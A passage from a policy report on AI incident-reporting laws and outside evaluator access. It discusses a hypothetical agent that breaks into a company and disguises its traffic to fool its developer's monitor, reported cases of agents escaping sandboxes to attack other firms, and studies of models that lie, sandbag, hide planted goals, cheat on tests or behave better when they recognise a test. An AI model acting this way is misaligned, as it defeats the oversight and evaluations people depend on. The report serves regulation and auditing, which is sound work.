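| Monday 19 April | A patient received the wrong dose because of an overwritten record | Reportable by 4 May | Reportable by 22 April | Serious harm to health also reportable, by 4 May |
| Wednesday 12 May | The incident is still unresolved | No further duty | No further duty | First update due |
| Friday 28 May | The incident is resolved | No further duty | No further duty | Final report due by 27 July |

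Every deadline runs from when the company learns of the break-in, so four days pass before any of them starts. If the company had poor logs and noticed the break-in only in June, its first report could be delayed by two months without missing a deadline. The state deadlines therefore give a company little incentive to search thoroughly for incidents, although its framework may commit it to monitoring.

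On 9 April the developer knows that its model has broken into a company and copied private medical records. Neither state requires a report, because nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. In Europe, the break-in would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The disguised traffic makes the American position harder to judge. The agent deceived its developer, but the company's lawyers could argue that the incident is exempt because it happened during an evaluation. The exemption applies only if the evaluation was designed to elicit "this behavior". The company designed this test to see whether the model could attack dummy targets, not whether it would trick the company's own monitor, so the exemption probably doesn't apply. A better argument is that the trick didn't demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the act doesn't explain.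 If the company accepts that the trick did, it must report to New York by Thursday but could wait until the end of the month to report to California.

The injury makes the incident reportable, because the company lost control of a model and somebody was hurt as a result. If clinics are still using other overwritten records, the company must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, by Tuesday 20 April. Neither state would have required a report if a nurse had spotted the wrong dose in time and the agent had not disguised its traffic.

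### The breaches of 2026

The closest real case is OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face. According to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the company over roughly two and a half days in July 2026. Hugging Face reported that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently in search of answers to a cybersecurity test.

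Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, say that the breach triggered no mandatory report because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. They are probably right that no report was required, since nobody has reported an injury from the breach. But they slightly overstate the exemption for evaluations, which covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer. If the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors during the attack, the company would also have to argue that this didn't demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe to justify not reporting it.

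OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). According to its own technical report, OpenAI had discovered the day before that its agents were probably responsible. None of the three regimes would have required it to disclose the breach so quickly. But because the disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could decide what to include and whether to disclose similar incidents. OpenAI also agreed to the outside inquiry that followed.

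The European position is less clear. A cyberattack fits the Code's list, but CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models involved hadn't been released. The AI Act defines a provider as a company that puts a model on the EU market, so it is debatable how far the Act's duties extend to an unreleased model.

A second case shows how long a victim can wait to be told when no deadline applies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website among the incidents that came to light after the Hugging Face breach. In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

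The delay after discovery was therefore between ten and 40 days. Even ten days is more than three times as long as New York will allow for reporting a critical safety incident. But opening the files wouldn't have counted as one, because reading a private file doesn't injure anyone. The EU's category for fundamental rights wouldn't clearly cover it either, since that category concerns breaches of EU law. SB 53 also doesn't require a developer to tell the victim about any incident.

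### What the European Commission can demand

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that the act requires a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider has complied. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. Before the request is sent, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, where they can settle what information exists and what would be useful. The act's scientific panel of independent experts can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work.

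Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. The office can do this if the documents didn't show whether the company had complied, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights, so a company might dispute a demand for them, though the wording seems broad enough to include them.

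The Commission may also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, which matters because few officials have tested a frontier model. The experts must be independent of any AI provider. This could rule out some of the most experienced candidates, because many of the people who have tested frontier models work for developers or depend on them for contracts.

In the April example, the developer's first report would reach the AI Office on 14 April. The office might then request the agent's logs and the sandbox settings. If the logs didn't show whether the model would disguise its traffic again, the office could ask for access to the model and rerun the test with its own experts. Under SB 53, no state official could do either, because the Office of Emergency Services can receive and review reports but can't demand documents or test a model.

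The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer or refusing access. For the example developer, 3% of revenue is $18 million, which is so close to €15 million that the limit that applied would depend on the exchange rate. Either limit is many times the $1 million that California can seek for a single violation. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict or recall its model.

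The Commission sent its first binding requests for information in late August 2026, the month these powers took effect. A request doesn't mean a company has broken the law, but companies that used to cooperate voluntarily can now be fined for careless answers.

### American investigations

American regulators have had to rely mostly on older, general laws about business conduct. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, September 2026) reported that an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed an industry-wide investigation. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices and can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, so it doesn't need to wait for a critical safety incident before asking questions. A false claim about how carefully a company tests its models could be enough. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety*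 (Axios, September 2026) reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted it.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, went further by suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, after serving it with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua and CBS News, the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires the state to show that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline under SB 53.

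Much of the complaint nonetheless concerns disclosure. Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. He calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. According to the Associated Press, the complaint says that nobody knows the full extent of the violations because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations".

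No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. The count of 80 may also combine incidents of very different severity, from an agent reaching a forbidden website for a few seconds to one attacking another company. If most of the undisclosed incidents were trivial, the gap between 27 and 80 would matter less.

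Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state is seeking penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the total would be $400,000. The total might be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and is asking for binding orders to change its practices. Those orders could affect a company of OpenAI's size far more than the penalties.

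### How wide the definition should be

New York's legislature originally passed a broader rule. The RAISE Act of 2025 defined a *safety incident* to include any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", as the law firm Willkie (2025) explained before the governor signed the act. The sponsor's spokesman told San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that hadn't yet led to harm (*California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*). The newspaper gave as examples a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model, and a loss of human control. Hundreds of agents breaking out of a sandbox to attack a company would very likely have qualified. The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's.

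The argument for going back to something like it is that most of the useful information comes from near misses. Disasters that kill more than 50 people should be rare, and a regulator who hears only about those will learn too late to prevent the first. SB 53's findings describe incident reports as a way to tell authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks". An emerging risk may not have hurt anybody yet, so a definition that usually requires an injury defeats part of the law's purpose. Earlier reports would also let officials notice when the same fault appeared at several companies, which no single company could see on its own.

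The opposing argument is that regulators would be overwhelmed by trivial reports. Agents run in large numbers and often do things nobody asked for, such as opening a blocked web page or deleting the wrong test file. Any of these might be called a loss of control. A company facing a penalty of up to $3 million would report them all as a precaution, and officials, who must review every report, could miss a serious one. Short deadlines would also take engineers away from containing an incident to write the report. And because the deadlines start running when a company learns of an incident, a wider reporting duty might discourage companies from looking for small failures.

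OpenAI's figures suggest that the number of reports would be manageable for now. A small office could handle eighty reports from one of the largest developers, although the number will rise as companies run more agents. Setting a single deadline for every kind of event is a bigger problem. A rule could require a company to report within days when its model breaks into someone else's system or when someone steals the model's weights, and let it list contained failures in the quarterly summary it already sends. The European Code does some of this by setting deadlines according to the type of harm and letting companies combine similar incidents in one report.

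New York could make some of this change without new legislation, because its office may consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly anonymised figures on the incidents it has reviewed. If the first report contains few or no incidents, the most likely explanation will be the narrow definition, given how many incidents OpenAI alone has acknowledged.

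## How much access an outside evaluator needs

The rules on outside evaluation rarely specify how deeply an evaluator may look into a model. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, and SB 53 doesn't require any. Evaluators usually want more than developers offer, and developers reply that deep access would endanger their trade secrets and model weights. Recent experiments suggest that the access an evaluator needs depends on the claim she is checking, so it makes little sense to argue about access in general. She can check some claims with a few thousand prompts but couldn't prove others even with a million.

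### What each depth makes possible

With black-box access, an evaluator can find out how a system responds to a particular request. No document can settle whether the example developer's product, with its filters on, will explain how to make a nerve agent to a user who claims to be a chemistry teacher, so she has to make the request herself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the minimum for an informative audit because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. Black-box access also works on any kind of model.

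With grey-box access, an evaluator can also estimate how close a model came to doing something it never did in testing. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose the model refuses a dangerous request 100 times out of 100. It might still comply once in 10,000 attempts, which would matter for a product with millions of users. With outputs alone, the evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it comply at least once. If she can see the probabilities, a single attempt shows how likely the model was to begin its reply with "Sure" instead of a refusal. This is only a rough guide to whether the model would comply, since a reply that begins with "Sure" can still turn into a refusal.

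White-box access can help show that a model lacks some tendency, which is hard to do with prompts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an evaluator testing whether a model panders to its users' political views. Prompts may turn up cases of pandering, but finding none doesn't prove much. With access to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, the evaluator can train a small program to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the program fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. A better program might succeed, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive.

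An evaluator can't answer some questions by examining the model alone. To check whether a company's monitoring covers every agent it runs in-house, for example, the evaluator needs a list of those agents, the monitoring code and the logs, and probably a conversation with the engineers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) includes this question among those that depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model. Apollo Research tests models for deception and has an interest in wider access. METR has asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Evaluators needn't publish the material they see. Apollo Research suggests that an outsider could review the sensitive details of a training run and report only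 the conclusion.

### The case against relying on prompts

Casper and colleagues made the best-known early case for deeper access. When they wrote, outside evaluators of the leading proprietary models had mostly been limited to sending prompts and reading the outputs. The paper makes three main points about what those evaluators were missing.

One use of white-box access is searching for failures. A model can receive so many possible inputs that an evaluator who tries them by hand has to guess which ones will cause problems. White-box access lets her guide the search with *gradients*, which show how small changes to the input would alter the output. Researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 on an open model, where they could see the gradients, and then tried them on the closed models.

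Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge often remains. *Fine-tuning*, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can undo most of that safety training with only a few harmful examples. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model therefore learns what it could do for someone who stole the weights or got around the refusals.

Background information also helps. An evaluator who has seen the company's own test results can test what the company didn't. If she knows what data the model was trained on, she can check whether it included the test questions, which would make a high score meaningless.

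Casper and colleagues conclude that deeper access allows much more scrutiny, and that an audit report should state what access the auditor had. They also cite Google, which told EU lawmakers in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. They call that claim unsubstantiated. Their paper shows that deeper access makes more tests possible, but it surveys techniques without measuring how much more an auditor finds with each one, so it doesn't establish how often those tests change an audit's conclusion.

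### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) turns the argument into terms a company and an evaluator could put in a contract. It divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

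| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs before release; checkpoints from training; a version without safety training; the raw chain of thought; a switch to turn filters off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; control over how the model picks tokens; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
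| Training data | Topics and sources left out; topics with dangerous uses left in; subjects of the safety training | Nothing | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the company selected them |
| Setup | The system prompt; the model's tools and permissions | Non-public settings for tools and data; settings for generating text | The design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| The company's own tests | Statements about the results, including any conflicting ones | A detailed description of the methods | Full reports and transcripts |
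| Safeguards | A list; how the filters work and how well they perform | Nothing | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

These levels don't quite match the usual labels. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought as black-box, although many people would call it grey-box. They also count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues put it under white-box. A contract that promised only "grey-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute about what it covers, so it would be safer to list the permissions.

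The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less generally have to rely on tools they already have, and lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. But a longer evaluation leaves more time for the model to change before release.

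The paper matches AL1 to the Code's "best practice" standard, AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. This is Charnock and colleagues' interpretation, and the AI Office may not share it. Under the Code, outsiders who monitor a model after release get the version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought. The researchers infer that evaluators should get the same access before release because the security risks are similar. That seems reasonable, but the Code doesn't explicitly require it. The researchers also warn that meeting one of the first two standards won't necessarily satisfy the Code.

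The standards can also change, because they depend on what companies do. In January 2026 the paper put white-box access at AL3, partly because no outside evaluator had tried it on a closed model. In November, OpenAI agreed to let Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, analyse its models during training runs, as ITPro reported. If other developers make similar agreements, white-box access could become the state of the art. A company that wanted to keep the standard low would therefore have a reason not to be the first to grant more access.

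Charnock and colleagues argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another. An evaluator who can only send prompts will struggle to find a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, even if she has the whole training dataset. But they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since an evaluator who can see token probabilities needs fewer samples to get a precise answer.

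### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured these trade-offs directly in a November 2026 paper. They replaced the human auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that learns one auditing task from labelled examples. This let them run the same audit thousands of times with different resources.

The researchers varied the probe's access, data and computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the raw score or probabilities behind that output, and further levels added the model's *hidden layers*, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. Data meant the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use. Computing power meant the probe's size, counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. For each combination, the researchers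 trained a probe 64 times and tested it on examples it hadn't seen. They then drew lines through the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. Where a line slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

#### Estimating unfairness

In one task, the probe estimated the gap in how a model treats two groups. If a hiring tool recommends 60% of men and 40% of women, the gap is 0.20. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on artificial data so that they knew each model's true gap, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries at a time.

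With a reasonably large probe, raising the number of queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Adding access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs and the auditor mainly needs more outputs to estimate it. The extra queries matter because an error of 0.10 would make the hiring tool's gap of 0.20 look like 0.10 or 0.30.

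#### Detecting falsified answers

Another task tested whether an auditor could catch a dishonest developer. The auditor sent a query, and the developer returned either the model's real response or the model's response to a different query. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar query that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The test used 1,500 small models.

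The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen falsified answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

With access to outputs alone, the probe's score stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Access to the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. These gains are averages over all the amounts of data and computing power, and they bring the average score to about 0.69, which is useful but far from reliable. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

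A developer can easily change a model's answer from "yes" to "no", but would find it much harder to invent several layers of calculation that fit both the query and the answer. An auditor still needs enough examples to notice when the calculations don't fit.

#### Detecting lies

The last task used real language models. The researchers took transcripts from four open-weight models, made by Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told each model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a statement was true. An answer counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe's input included the question and the answer but not the instructions.

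| What the probe could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to a single hidden layer helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. Almost all of the benefit came from that layer, the one nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

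The averages combine very different results for different models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Full access raised the Mistral score by 0.21. Mistral's model was also the only one for which more data could make up for the missing layers. A regulator who tested only Gemma before setting an access requirement might ask for too little access.

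The researchers then tried the same probes on kinds of lie that weren't in the training data. In one, a model denied knowing something after the user announced a harmful purpose. In another, a model changed its usual answer under pressure. With the most data and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the lies under pressure, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing.

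Deeper access sometimes lowered the probe's scores. On the lies told under pressure, scores were highest when the probe was given only the reply and a summary of its token probabilities, and fell slightly as hidden layers were added. Once the probe had access to those layers, more transcripts also tended to lower its scores. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probe had learned details peculiar to its training examples, such as traces of the instruction to lie. This is a serious problem for auditors, who can't know in advance what kind of lie a new model might tell.

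#### How far the results carry over

The numbers won't transfer to a frontier model. Two of the three tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the third used open-weight models and a benchmark of staged lies. The simulated auditor couldn't read documents, follow up a suspicion or choose its next question based on the last answer. It also learned from examples labeled with the right answers, which a real auditor rarely has. "Access" in the experiment meant looking at hidden layers, so the results don't cover fine-tuning, which Casper and colleagues consider one of the main advantages of deep access.

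The broader finding is easier to trust, because each result has a simple explanation that doesn't depend on the size of the model. An auditor needs many outputs to estimate an average, and needs evidence beyond the outputs to check whether they are false. Goyal and colleagues recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. An outside group that is denied access to a model's internals could then ask for more queries, which would burden the developer less and might work as well for some questions.

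### Looking for something nobody has described

In those experiments, the auditor knew what to look for. Finding a fault that nobody has described is harder, and the evidence is mixed on whether more access helps.

Supporters of deep access often cite an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked auditors to identify it. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the weights and training data uncovered the objective, while a team with only API access did not. This is good evidence that some combination of deeper access and information helps, but because the successful auditors had both the weights and the data, we can't separate the effects of the two.

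Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *AuditBench*, and its results favour simpler tools. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses at the planted behaviour each time. An investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was correct.

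With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools worked without access to the model's internals and raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts and sent them in unusual formats, for example by supplying the opening words of the model's reply. Tools that read or altered the internals helped on some models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the most favourable group. On other models, they made little difference or made results worse. One technique, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the overall success rate to 22.3%.

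This is a useful warning against treating internal access as valuable in itself, but it may understate what experts could do with it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes had good evidence from a tool but failed to use it or couldn't separate it from noise. The best tools also needed more access than a normal customer gets, since many chat products don't let users write the start of a reply or remove the chat format. A developer could provide these features without revealing anything about the weights, and outside evaluators should probably ask for them before asking for activations.

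*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether evaluators can detect *sandbagging*, which means hiding an ability during a test. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, worked on it with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team trained some models to underperform and others to behave oddly but honestly. Another team tried to tell them apart but couldn't do so reliably at any level of access. Probes of the models' internals did better than reading transcripts but also raised false alarms.

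Fine-tuning was more successful at bringing out hidden ability. After the researchers trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, they all performed at their full ability. Some honest models improved too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That matters little to an evaluator who only needs to know how capable the model is.

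Researchers planted the fault in all three studies, so the results can only show which methods find the kinds of faults researchers thought to plant. Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, argues that such studies aren't strong evidence that an evaluation of a real model missed nothing. This objection is fair, and it applies however much access the evaluator has.

### Models that recognise tests

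Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave better as a result, so black-box results may not show how a system would behave in practice. Cen and Alur wrote in 2024 that such results are guaranteed to show this, which now looks too strong.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that searched for files with names such as "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader would reward. He puts the rate of such awareness of being tested at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in later experimental models. Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs, based an argument for white-box access on this problem in May 2026.

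Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that evaluators need to see a model's activations and have a way to suppress its recognition that it is being tested. The paper reasons that if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence about its behaviour in use. Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in the chain of thought, but a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. Its activations may still show the recognition, and suppressing it would let evaluators see how the model behaves without it.

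An experiment on OpenAI's o3 model supports the premise that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When researchers deleted reasoning about being tested from the model's chain of thought, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required more than black-box access, since an ordinary user can't edit a model's reasoning, but it didn't require access to the model's activations.

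The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model. The model's chain of thought mentioned a test 0.8% of the time, while analysis of its activations estimated that it recognised a test without saying so 6.5% of the time. If that is correct, an evaluator who read only the chain of thought would miss most of the cases. But the estimate could be too high or too low, because it comes from probes and a tool that turns activations into words, and nobody has an independent record of when the model recognised a test. Goyal and colleagues' results on unfamiliar lies are a reason to be careful with such probes.

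Prompts alone therefore can't support a claim that a model is trustworthy when nobody is watching, and access to its activations may not be enough either. The argument has little bearing on claims about what a model can do for a user who asks openly, unless there is reason to think the model is hiding its abilities.

Apollo Research asks for at least the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the activations. It also proposes *access parity*, under which outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own testers had, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This rule is attractive because it adjusts as methods improve, and because a company can hardly call a technique useless after relying on it. But it would let a company limit outsiders to shallow access by testing its own models badly. A fixed minimum such as AL2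 would help to prevent that.

### Three claims by the example developer

Suppose the example developer wants outsiders to check three claims before it releases its model on Monday 1 March 2027. An evaluation of 20 business days would have to begin by Monday 1 February. The developer does better to decide how much access to give based on each claim, because giving everyone the deepest access would be slow and would expose more of its secrets than necessary.

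| Claim | Access | Data | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product helps with fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary requests for a nerve agent recipe | Black-box, with filters on | About 3,000 prompts | 10 business days, and a repeat after release |
| The model doesn't double the success of biology graduates in a planning exercise | AL2, including fine-tuning and a version without refusals | About 160 participants | 20 business days, after recruitment |
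| The model behaves no worse when it doesn't recognise a test | AL3, with means to suppress recognition | At least 200 runs with recognition suppressed and 200 without | More than 20 business days |

The claim about nerve agents concerns the model's outputs, so the evaluator mainly needs to see a lot of them. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, 3,000 independent prompts would have only a 5% chance of producing no failures. Seeing none would therefore support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level, but only for the kinds of request she sampled, and a determined attacker would try stranger ones.

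The evaluator should also guard against a company that gives her account a stricter version of the product. The experiment on falsified answers suggests that she might never notice this from the outputs. The easiest remedy is to repeat some of the prompts after release through ordinary paid accounts, with the company's written permission but without telling it which accounts she is using. This doesn't require the company to reveal any confidential information.

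An outside evaluator might test a claim about biology from a company's safety framework, using a comparison group that has only a search engine. Testing the finished product would be misleading, because a low score might show only that the filters work. The evaluator needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and she should fine-tune it on a few correct answers in case it is underperforming. She should also read how the company ran its own test, so that she doesn't repeat its mistakes.

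The number of participants needed depends on how often people succeed without the model. If 20% of the search-engine group succeed, the evaluator needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 40%. Testing 160 people at 16 a day takes ten business days. Fine-tuning the model beforehand and grading the answers afterwards take a week each, which brings the total to 20 business days. Access to the model's activations would add little to this study, so the company doesn't need to offer it.

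The claim about tests needs the deepest access. The evaluator has to run the same tasks with and without suppressing the model's recognition of tests, and compare how often it misbehaves. She also needs training records to see whether the company trained the model on similar tests, and models with planted faults to check that her probes work. According to ITPro, OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research addresses a similar question and provides similar access: selected models, training data, flagged behaviours and records of interventions.

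An outside evaluator would need about 200 runs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise as large as o3's, from 13% to 24%. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 13% to 15%, she would need about 4,700 in each. Her report should therefore state the smallest difference she could have detected. If she has only ruled out a large gap, the company shouldn't claim that its model behaves the same way in both conditions.

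## Tests before release and reviews of a developer's risk report

An evaluator can check a developer's claims without working inside the company, either by testing a model shortly before its release or by reading the developer's risk report and questioning the company about it. Testing lets her produce her own evidence but gives her little time. A review usually gives her more time, but she has to depend mostly on evidence that the company selects.

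### Testing before release

Governments test American models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that its AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would get access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after their release. That November the American institute and its British counterpart, now the UK AI Security Institute, published the results of a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test covered biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards.

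Private evaluators such as METR negotiate their own terms. METR's *Updates* page lists tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A tester who uses a model through a programming interface can't tell whether the company has a tool or setting that makes the model perform better in-house. For its test of GPT-5, METR therefore asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist" of facts that METR needed to assume. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a similar list later used with Anthropic. Anthropic had to say, for example, whether METR's access was enough to match the best performance the company had seen, and whether the chain of thought METR saw was the raw text.

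Outside evaluators lack time more than any other resource. Some have had only about a week, well short of the 20 business days in the Code of Practice. A short test is more likely to miss a danger than to give a false alarm, because evaluators need time to find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability.

Suppose a model does something dangerous on average once in every 1,000 runs. An evaluator needs three days to set up her software and can then do 50 runs a day. In a five-day test, she completes 100 runs and has about a 10% chance of seeing the behaviour. In a 20-day test, she completes 850 runs and has a 57% chance. The second test is four times as long but allows more than eight times as many runs, because setup takes three days either way.

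Test results depend on evaluators' effort as well as the number of runs. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model could plausibly do hour-long software tasks reliably with much more expensive supporting software, such as a program that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. Few evaluators could build and tune such a program in a week.

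Haste can also lead evaluators to overestimate a model's ability. Models sometimes cheat on tests, and an evaluator who has no time to read the transcripts may count the cheating as skill and fail to notice that the model cheats. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6, reports that METR found 19 cheating runs while measuring how long a task the model could complete.

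### The European duty to use outside evaluators

The Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. The evaluators must know the type of risk, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets.

The Code lets a company skip outside testing for a given risk in two cases. The first is when the model is at least as safe in that respect as one already judged acceptable. The second is when the company searched early but couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A company that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

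To release its model on Monday 1 March 2027 after a full 20-day evaluation, the example developer would have to publish such a call by Monday 4 January. That leaves no time between the call and the test to negotiate a contract, so the company should start in the autumn of 2026. A company could also exploit the exception by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept and then reporting that it had found nobody, so the AI Office would need to read the terms as well as the call.

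### From testing a model to reviewing an argument

A test before release comes too late to catch harm from a model that the company already uses internally. METR argued in a January 2025 article that such testing is therefore not an adequate way to manage risk. A risk report can also cover internal use.

Anthropic published its first sabotage risk report in October 2025, as practice for obligations it might later take on under its own safety framework. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

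METR's review began on 20 August, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft and its planned redactions. The team could discuss the material with Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, but at first couldn't share it with the rest of METR. Anthropic also provided its internal review, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that Claude Opus 4 didn't require stricter safeguards. It also gave METR the permission it needed to talk to Apollo Research about Apollo's tests of an early checkpoint.

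### Assurances, questions and interviews

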